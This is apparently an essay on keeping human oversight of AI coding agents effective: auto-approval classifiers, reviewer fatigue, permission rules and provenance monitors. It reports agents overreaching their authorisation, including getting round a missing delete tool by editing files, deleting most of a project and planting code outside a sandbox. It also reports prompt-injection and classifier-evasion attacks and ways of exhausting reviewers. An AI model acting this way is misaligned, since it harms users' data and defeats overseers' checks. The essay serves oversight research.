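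The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue well, but Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the position depended partly on how quickly people worked, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who answered quickly from the start.

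Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses. Early in a session, before they had seen 50 prompts, testers still approved about five in six dangerous commands. A break that fully restored a tired reviewer would therefore raise the catch rate only from about 5 percent to 17 percent. The bigger problem seems to be that testers didn't examine the prompts closely even when fresh, perhaps because they trusted the agent or just wanted to finish the task.

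### How far the result carries over

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had no files to lose and may not have known which ones mattered. Professional developers might do better on a project they care about. On the other hand, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious. The overall effect of these differences is hard to judge, but a developer would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to come near 89 percent.

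The planted commands were swapped in at random, so they had no connection with what the user had asked for. This probably helped the classifier, which mainly compares actions with the user's request. Real mistakes are often closer to the task, and the request can seem to permit them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

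Anthropic also reports only how many dangerous commands the classifier and the testers each blocked. Someone who blocked every request would score 100 percent, so a fair comparison needs the false-alarm rates too. The classifier's rate of 0.4 percent in March suggests that it wasn't blocking everything, although Anthropic had revised the classifier by August. There is no such figure for the testers.

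The 52 cases from March are closer to real work. They came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. The classifier missed 17 percent of them, or about nine, and with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed and includes some that a person stopped. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully approved each action. It advised against using auto mode in place of careful review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it repeated the advice about high-stakes changes.

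That advice fits the experiment if some reviewers click through prompts as the testers did, adding almost nothing to the classifier, while others read them. If a careful reviewer caught half of the dangerous commands that the classifier allows, the combined catch rate would rise from 89.0 to 94.5 percent. The experiment provides little evidence of how many developers review this carefully, or for how many prompts they can keep doing so.

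### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The agent did harm scoring 7 or higher without an explicit request from the user in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

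The sessions came from real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment, but they were not randomly assigned to a mode. Developers with sensitive systems may have stayed with manual approval, in which case their sessions would contain more serious harm regardless of who answered the prompts. Broad allow-rules also stay active in manual mode, so some of the harmful commands may never have produced a prompt.

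The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they could differ because of what the safety systems flagged rather than how often harm occurred. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and serious unrequested harm occurred in 10 of each. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if blocked actions in auto mode made the safety systems more likely to flag a harmless session. There is no evidence that it happened, but ruling it out would require the rate of harm among all sessions, or a trial that randomly assigned developers to a mode.

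### Outside tests and criticism

Auto mode did worse in independent tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the early version on 128 deliberately ambiguous system-administration tasks. The intent of each request was clear, but its exact target, reach or level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

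Part of the problem was that the classifier does not review edits inside the project folder, which made up more than a third of the 253 actions. When an agent lacked the usual tool for removing something, it sometimes got the same result by editing the underlying files. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32 percent of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they chose hard cases while Anthropic drew on everyday work. The result does suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly people word their requests.

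In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a later version in October on two sets of tasks in which a reasonable request could lead an agent to do damage.

| | Tasks ending in harm, no approval | Tasks ending in harm, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 682 ordinary development tasks | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| 102 tasks with the harm hidden in a program the agent runs | 71.6% | 62.7% |

On the ordinary tasks, auto mode prevented about a quarter of the harm. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely, 44 percent instead of 57, because it declined or paused more often. The difference on the hidden-harm tasks was nine tasks out of 102, which could be due to chance. In those tasks, the command looked harmless. For example, a command to rebuild a program may delete only old build files in one project but the source code in another, depending on a file the command refers to.

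Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, so their results apply more to the classifier's design than to the exact product. The agent ran in different software with auto mode than without it, which may explain some of the difference in results. Many tasks ended without harm because the agent never tried anything dangerous, so the percentages are not miss rates.

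Neither team tested people on the same tasks, so the studies are not evidence that permission prompts would have worked better. A person who sees only the command to rebuild the program has no better way of knowing what it will delete unless they open the file, and few people would do that for every request. The studies are still a good reason to distrust the 89 percent figure as a general measure of safety.

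The programmer Simon Willison made a similar assessment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the day after Anthropic's August announcement. He agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe, but noted that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a code package might include instructions to download a file before running its tests, and that file could steal the user's data. Willison did not see how any version of auto mode could prevent this, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

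Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4 percent. But repeats of the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4 percent. Without the classifier, an average of 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded, so most of the protection in this test came from the models' own resistance.

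In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the attacks, including some that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic. This drop is encouraging, but the attacks were much more malicious than the mistakes an agent usually makes.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

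OpenAI introduced a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the agent can by default write files inside the project folder but has no network access. It can do a lot of work within those limits and needs approval only to go beyond them.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how a second agent takes over these approvals. Like Anthropic, they had seen users approve commands they did not understand, turn off the restrictions or write rules that allowed any command beginning with "python".

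An illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI shows how much attention the arrangement saves. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without a review, and the other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found an acceptable alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

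Answering 720 prompts at five seconds each would take an hour. An overseer who had only three requests to review in that hour could spend 20 minutes on each, long enough to read the relevant files and work out what the command would do. This is the best argument for letting software answer routine prompts. But the overseer then reviews only the requests that the reviewing agent has refused, so any mistakes among the 713 approvals go unexamined unless somebody checks a sample of them.

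Auto-review approved about 99 percent of requests, a higher rate than the one Anthropic took as a sign of reflexive clicking. Approval rate is therefore a poor way to judge any reviewer, human or machine. Artificial cases of agents exceeding their instructions are a better test, and Auto-review correctly refused 90.3 percent of them. That is close to the 89 percent in Anthropic's experiment, but the cases were different, and Trębacz and colleagues did not measure how many of their cases people would have caught.

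They also warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it never reviews what an agent does inside the sandbox. An agent could plant harmful code there that runs later, outside the sandbox, when the programmer opens a file. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happened inside the project folder, which Auto-review would not have checked.

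### Where people still check

Anthropic's developers have moved much of their review from single commands to finished changes. @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese report on how the Claude Code team works, describes a classifier that sorts each proposed change by risk. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest need it from two. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes more than doubled, while the share the team later had to reverse fell by over 40 percent. The team also improved its automated checks and coding agents over that period, so the sorting may explain only part of the improvement.

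Some of Anthropic's customers decide for themselves which actions to review. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, turns auto mode off when the agent reviews colleagues' code, so he can read each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers for publicity, and nobody has counted the errors they catch. But they answer far fewer prompts than the testers did, and they know before each prompt appears that a mistake would be hard to undo.

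## A simulated reviewer who tires

If reviewers become less careful as they answer more prompts, sending them fewer should help, but they will also see fewer of the dangerous actions. Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this trade-off for a coding agent. In the simulation, the safest policy leaves a substantial share of actions without human review. This result depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured.

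### Two ways to miss a danger

In the simulation, a trigger gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest. Actions below a threshold run automatically, while the others go to a reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action is:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Here load is the number of requests the reviewer has had so far, and C is their capacity. The reviewer never recovers between requests. A reviewer with C = 25 catches every danger among the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a danger by two percentage points, to 50 percent at the fiftieth request and 20 percent at the sixty-fifth, where it stays.

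To stop a dangerous action, the trigger has to escalate it and the reviewer has to catch it. If the trigger escalates a share s of the dangers and the reviewer catches an average share r̄ of those, then:

share of dangers caught = s × r̄

With a high threshold, s is small and many dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them. Lowering the threshold increases s, but if the trigger works well, the most dangerous actions are already above the threshold and the extra requests are mostly harmless. These requests add little to s and tire the reviewer before the later dangers arrive. The share of dangers caught therefore follows an inverted U as the escalation rate rises.

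### Results for 125 actions

Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, marking 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately difficult. Some hid a deletion command in encoded text, and others looked alarming but only deleted a folder of downloaded packages. In the simulation, actions labelled "approval" or "block" both count as dangerous.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangers missed at that rate | Dangers missed when everything is escalated |
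|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Choosing the best escalation rate lowers the miss rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. Capacity makes a bigger difference, since a reviewer with C = 50 who sees everything misses fewer dangers than one with C = 25 at the best escalation rate.

The safest rates do not apply to ordinary work, because two-thirds of these actions count as dangerous, whereas most of a coding agent's actions are harmless. The trigger also performed poorly on such hard cases, and could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly every safe one.

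The order of the list also affects the results. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly, the formula would give miss rates of 61, 52 and 36 percent for full escalation. The rates in the table are higher, which suggests that the dangerous actions tended to come late, when the simulated reviewer was tired.

Which of the actions are dangerous is also debatable. Turan had a language model label them in three reviewer roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Agreement between the roles was moderate, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic role labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The model's roles were deliberately given different attitudes to risk, so we can't infer from these figures how much human reviewers would disagree. The majority label of the three roles matched Turan's own for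 74 percent of the actions, so some of the "misses" in the table are matters of opinion.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, the dangers are spread evenly among them, and the reviewer has C = 25. If the reviewer checks all 100, the first 25 get perfect scrutiny, the next 40 get 59 percent on average and the last 35 get 20 percent, so the reviewer catches about 56 percent of the dangers.

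Now suppose a trigger escalates only 40 actions, which include 95 percent of the dangerous ones. The reviewer catches an average of 94 percent of the dangerous actions escalated, which is 0.95 × 0.94, or about 89 percent, of all dangerous actions. The table compares these results with those of some other arrangements under the same formula.

| What the reviewer sees | Dangers caught |
|---|---|
| All 100 actions, in order of arrival | 56% |
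| 40 actions chosen at random | 38% |
| 40 actions containing 95% of the dangers | 89% |
| All 100, with those 40 first | 91% |
| All 100, in four batches, if each break clears half the load | 90% |
| All 100, in four batches, if each break clears the whole load | 100% |

Asking the reviewer less often helps only if the trigger is good at picking out dangers. If the requests are chosen at random, the reviewer catches fewer dangers than under full escalation. To match full escalation, the 40 requests would have to contain at least 59 percent of the dangers.

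Full escalation also does well if the riskiest requests come first, because the reviewer reaches the dangerous ones before tiring on routine ones. But sorting requests this way means holding them back until there are several to sort, and the last 60 reviews in this example raise the catch by less than two percentage points.

The last two rows add recovery during breaks, which the simulation leaves out. If attention recovered fully during each break, a reviewer working in four batches of 25 requests would catch every danger. If each break cleared only half of the accumulated load, the reviewer would catch about as many dangers as with the trigger but would have to read 60 more requests. Neither row is evidence that breaks work this way, and in breast screening nobody has shown that breaks help readers find more cancers.

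### Tiring the reviewer on purpose

An attacker could exploit a reviewer who tires by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this for C = 25 with two thresholds. With the lower threshold, which escalates 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of getting past the reviewer. With the higher one, which escalates 26 percent, the chance stayed at zero up to about 100 harmless actions, then rose to 10 percent at around 110 and 80 percent by 250.

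The higher threshold therefore makes the attacker do more work but doesn't prevent the attack. The simulation also assumes that the malicious action itself gets escalated. A real attacker would try to make it look routine as well, and a higher threshold makes that easier.

### Earlier work on passing cases to people

The idea of a tiring reviewer, which Turan does not present as new, comes from research on learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Much of this research, however, assumes that the expert is equally accurate all day.

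*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) divides a fixed number of units of human effort among cases, and the chance of human error on each case depends on the effort spent on it. This is closer to the attention budget than Turan's formula, which counts requests, so a five-second request tires the reviewer as much as a ten-minute one.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) limit each expert's caseload. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to judge a case correctly, then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit. They tested it on applications to open bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average compared with the alternatives. It was clearly better than the main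 rival method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than random assignment.

A DeCCaF analyst never tires and stops reviewing at a set limit. Applying that limit to agent oversight would mean pausing the agents once the day's reviews are used up. Turan's reviewer has no such limit, so requests keep coming and the quality of review falls.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that defers some cases to a simulated expert whose accuracy changes with workload. The expert's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. Only the cases the expert handles add to fatigue, and the expert starts each session fresh. FALCON learns when to defer by trial and error, while keeping the expert's share of cases within a set range.

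Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday photographs and slides of colon tissue. It beat four earlier methods on all four sets, by 0.9 to 3 points on a 100-point score that averages accuracy over different divisions of the work. Allowing for fatigue helped much more when the expert tired faster. On the photographs, when they trained and tested each method on the same fatigue pattern, FALCON's lead over the next-best method was 0.8 points for an expert who hardly tired, 3.8 for one who tired normally and 5 for one who tired fast.

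Dividing the cases between human and AI worked better than giving them all to either one when the expert tired, but not when the expert hardly tired. This result resembles the inverted U and also rests on an assumed curve. But Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a decline that other researchers had measured in mammogram reading, where correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 cases, and FALCON still did better than the alternatives. That decline is much steeper than the one in the large English screening data.

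When FALCON spares a tired expert, the AI classifies the image instead, and it was right 65 percent of the time on the photographs. Agent oversight is different, because the action runs without any check when Turan's trigger spares the reviewer. Sparing the reviewer is safer if something else can still block the action, as the classifier in Claude Code can.

Reviewers can also be a bottleneck without tiring. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, modelled experts who are reliable but slow, so every escalated case delays the ones behind it. They proved that the best threshold for escalation rises as the queue grows and falls when the AI becomes less reliable. If too many cases arrive while the AI is performing badly, no threshold can both maintain safety and keep the queue from growing indefinitely. Fatigue would make this worse, because the experts would make more mistakes when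 the queue was longest.

### Comparison with real reviewers

None of these simulations uses answers from people reviewing an agent's actions. The closest measurement comes from the experiment in which Anthropic's testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Turan's formula gives roughly the same relative decline for a capacity between 10 and 25. But the formula assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

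Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the simulated miss rate is probably too low. The reviewer's starting catch rate also affects which remedy helps most. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example catches 17 percent of the dangers among the first 50 requests and 5 percent among the rest. Sending all 100 actions then catches 11 percent of the dangers, sending only the 40 chosen by the trigger catches 16 percent, and sending four batches with perfect recovery between them catches 17 percent. Asking less often still helps, but more than 80 percent of the dangers get through in every case. If better prompts doubled the reviewer's catch rate at every stage, sending all 100 actions would catch 22 percent, compared with 17 percent from perfect breaks alone.

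Scrutiny may also decline over periods much longer than a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents in public software projects over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and comments per review fell by 22 percent. The code changes did not get noticeably smaller, and approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects.

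Reviewers may have approved more code because they grew careless, but the agents also received updates during those months, and Yu, Jia and colleagues did not measure whether the code improved. If it did, approving more of it was reasonable. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited in a longer queue. If reviewers did grow careless over those months, an hour's break would do little to reverse it.

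The same data offer a limited test of the break at C that Turan assumes. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found that a straight line fitted the rise in approvals better than a series of sudden jumps. This counts against an abrupt collapse in reviewing, but not against a curve that stays level for a while and then bends. They also found that the reviewers' comments stayed about as varied and specific as before, so an organisation could not detect the change just by checking whether the comments still looked thoughtful.

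Interviews point to causes of careless review other than fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through prompts they recognised and skipping reviews when short of time. A reviewer in a hurry can skip even the first review of the day, and a lower escalation rate would help only by leaving more time for each request.

Rest doesn't help either when the reviewer can't tell what a harmless-looking command will do, as in the hidden-harm tests of auto mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, of which 105 involved the user's review. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

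## Approving rules or consequences instead of single actions

Sending a reviewer fewer requests helps little if the requests don't show what the agent is about to do. Designers have tried standing rules, which settle whole classes of action in advance so that people make fewer decisions, and richer requests, which give people more information for each decision. The 2026 experiments support richer requests more than standing rules, although all were short and most were small.

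### Prompts that show a command and not its effect

Among the reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts. The uninformative prompts help explain why people turn on automatic approval. The command "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but approving it lets the agent run anything the script contains. A person who can't tell a safe request from a dangerous one loses little protection by switching the prompts off, and may avoid hundreds of interruptions in a session. Public reports mostly describe failures, so the counts don't show how often either problem occurs.

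Rules about commands have a similar weakness. In 52 of the reports, a filter judged a command by its text rather than its effect. An agent barred from using the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python. Strict rules also block legitimate work, which leads people to remove them. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off delete protection so the agent could clear duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

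### Four standing rules

A standing rule can cover an action's consequences instead of its wording. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions as it tidied an inbox, arranged a ride to the airport and finished some travel plans. Eleven actions belonged to the task, and the other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. The overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling and reading the user's bank transactions.

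One group approved or denied every action. The second group had automated review. A language model had already let eight actions run and escalated the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

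| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching requests approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who had written rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Wrongful refusals were rare. The first two groups completed 94 and 97 percent of the required actions. Completion was also high with standing rules, where "never" blocked 11 of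 385 required actions.

Yan first assigned people at random, then put all later recruits in the rules group to even up the numbers. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap from approving every action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

The rules cut the number of prompts by 40 percent but saved little time, because setting them took about 31 seconds. If people behaved the same way on a second day, they would spend about 98 seconds answering prompts under the same rules, compared with 142 seconds if they had to approve every action.

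Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask," which left the decision to a later prompt, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The 67 percent approval rate slightly overstates this group's tendency to approve, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. But even if everyone who missed a prompt would have refused it, the rate would be 133 out of 245, or 54 percent, still well above the other groups. The reason for the difference can't be determined from the experiment, but perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already done the careful part.

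In the automated group, the trigger caught every overreaching action, and seven in ten of its alarms were real, a far better record than any hospital monitor's. Participants still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make them noticeably better at refusing such actions.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counts as overreach because nobody asked for it, but 88 percent of the participants asked to approve every action allowed it. Without that call, the approval rates in the last row of the table would be 32, 40 and 61 percent. Other approvals are harder to excuse. In the rules group, 56 requests matched something the same participant had earlier said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details,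 or they may have given the requests little thought.

### Where a rule can settle the matter

A rule works best when every action it covers should get the same answer. In the simulated day, both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything the task required. Only ten of the 35 people chose it. If all 35 had, the group's blocking rate would have risen from 40 to 54 percent, the same as automated review. But they didn't know in advance what the assistant would do, and an assistant sometimes has good reason to read a private message.

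A spending rule can fail when approval should depend on what the user asked for. In one example, a user asked for a $35 ride to the airport, and the assistant added $12 of travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass unasked. A rule against all purchases would block the ride, and a rule allowing them would let all three through. Any price limit high enough to allow the ride would also allow the two cheaper purchases.

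For the charity's conference, a rule that no deposit may exceed €1,000 would stop the €8,000 payment without using any of the overseer's attention. This works because the overseer knows roughly what a deposit should cost and software can read the amount. Yan suggests building such narrower rules from experience. After several approvals for one recipient, the system would offer to allow that recipient in future but still request approval for new ones.

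Rules about consequences also need something to classify each action. Yan set the categories by hand for the experiment and separately tested how well a language model classified 120 tools that agents can use. A simulated "never" rule that relied on the model's labels failed to block 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4 percent of those it shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to a person changed these figures to 11 and 7 percent.

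More experienced developers already combine rules with other checks. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 of them and found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it run and reviewing the result.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Some instructions can't be translated into rules about single actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into the report.

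| What the agent does | What a check of that step alone would find |
|---|---|
| Reads the invoices | Permitted, because the task requires it |
| Copies invoice rows into "report.csv" | Permitted, because the agent may create files |
| Sends "report.csv" to the auditor | Permitted, because the auditor is an approved recipient |

The agent has now sent the auditor what the user wanted to keep private. A rule allowing email to the auditor would let this through, and a rule blocking such email would also block the totals. An "ask" rule would show the user a prompt with a harmless-looking file name and the correct address.

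To catch this, software has to track where the file came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records the agent's tool calls instead of relying on the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links it to everything that went into it, directly or indirectly. That link alone isn't enough to identify a violation, because a file of totals also comes from the invoices. The monitor therefore compares how the agent made the file with what the user permitted. It classes the action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if part of the record is missing.

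Hossain and colleagues then tested what to show the reviewer. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The simplest had a short description of the action. The second gave the exact tool, file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of events in time order. The fourth had the same facts as the third but arranged them to show the combined effect, which was that an attachment drawn from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the instruction.

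Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions across all volunteers. Sessions took about 20 minutes. The workload score comes from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which higher numbers mean more demanding work.

| | Short description | Exact action | Log in time order | Same facts, arranged by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (of 120) | 54 | 68 | 81 | 91 |
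| Safe requests refused (of 120) | 10 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Workload | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Giving reviewers the facts raised the catch rate from 45 to 67.5 percent, which was most of the improvement. Arranging the facts by effect raised it to 76 percent, but this further gain is uncertain. The adjusted reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The evidence that this arrangement saved about five seconds per decision is only slightly stronger. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, the two versions each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30, so one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

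Better requests take about twice as long to answer, which matters when the overseer's time is limited. Suppose 100 requests arrive in an hour and the overseer has 30 minutes for them. At the median times in the table, the overseer could answer all 100 in 27 minutes if they had short descriptions, and would catch 45 percent of the dangers. If the requests arranged the facts by effect, the overseer could answer only 54. If those 54 were chosen at random, the overseer would catch 41 percent of the dangers, and the other 46 requests would run unseen. If a trigger picked 54 that included 95 percent of the dangers, the overseer would catch 72 percent of all dangers. Arranging the facts by effect therefore helps when something else has already reduced the number of requests.

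The monitor could also do some of that work by blocking actions itself. In a separate test without people, it reduced harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another. With the monitor blocking actions, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Both agents ran on small language models, and the test assumed a nearly complete record. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked every unknown case, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77 percent. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person with a note of what is missing.

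### Plans and finished answers

An overseer can also approve a plan before the agent starts. Anthropic's figures on rejected plans don't show whether this prevents harm, but *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence. Its 48 participants supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely people stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that used plans, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it appeared on the screen. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they could see that a moment called for judgment, not simply because they had the controls.

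A sensible plan can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at a large technology firm, each with 12 employees, using an agent called Magentic-UI. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a young visitor and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Reading the plan would not have revealed the estimate, because looking up the prices and comparing the totals is the right way to answer the question.

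The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed the steps, a cited explanation linked the answer to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants identified 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the explanation and 15 with the specification. Each summary covered different tasks, so some may have had errors that were easier to spot. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process seemed reasonable.

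In the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record and linked each item to the evidence for it. Every participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, or two more correct judgments out of 48. Judging from the published figures, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

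With the new display, participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by recording what the agent did. They still warn that a confident summary could be wrong, and they have not tested whether people would notice.

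Reviewers who put in more effort don't necessarily get better evidence either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and looked through an agent's output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others.

### Holding changes back until the review

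Software can let a person review an agent's finished file changes before they take effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files. The agent works as if its changes were real, but YoloFS keeps them separate until the user has seen a list of everything added, altered, renamed or deleted. The user then accepts or discards the changes, so one decision can replace many permission prompts. YoloFS also shows the agent what each command changed and lets it return to an earlier state.

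The researchers tested this on 11 ordinary-looking commands with destructive side effects. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and undid it in eight cases. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the job, such as when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it. The original files were still safe, because the user had not yet accepted the changes. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 responses from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often. However, a program gave all the responses, so the tests don't show whether a person would have spotted the missing source folder in the final list.

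A final review comes too late for some actions. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens files in sensitive places. It names the file instead of the command, and the user's answer can become a rule for that file, whichever command the agent tries next. The charity could likewise hold an agent's draft emails until the overseer has read them as a batch, provided none is urgent.

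### Choosing what to approve

Whether people should review single actions, rules or consequences depends on where the evidence of a mistake lies. The choice matters, as the conference agent's possible mistakes show.

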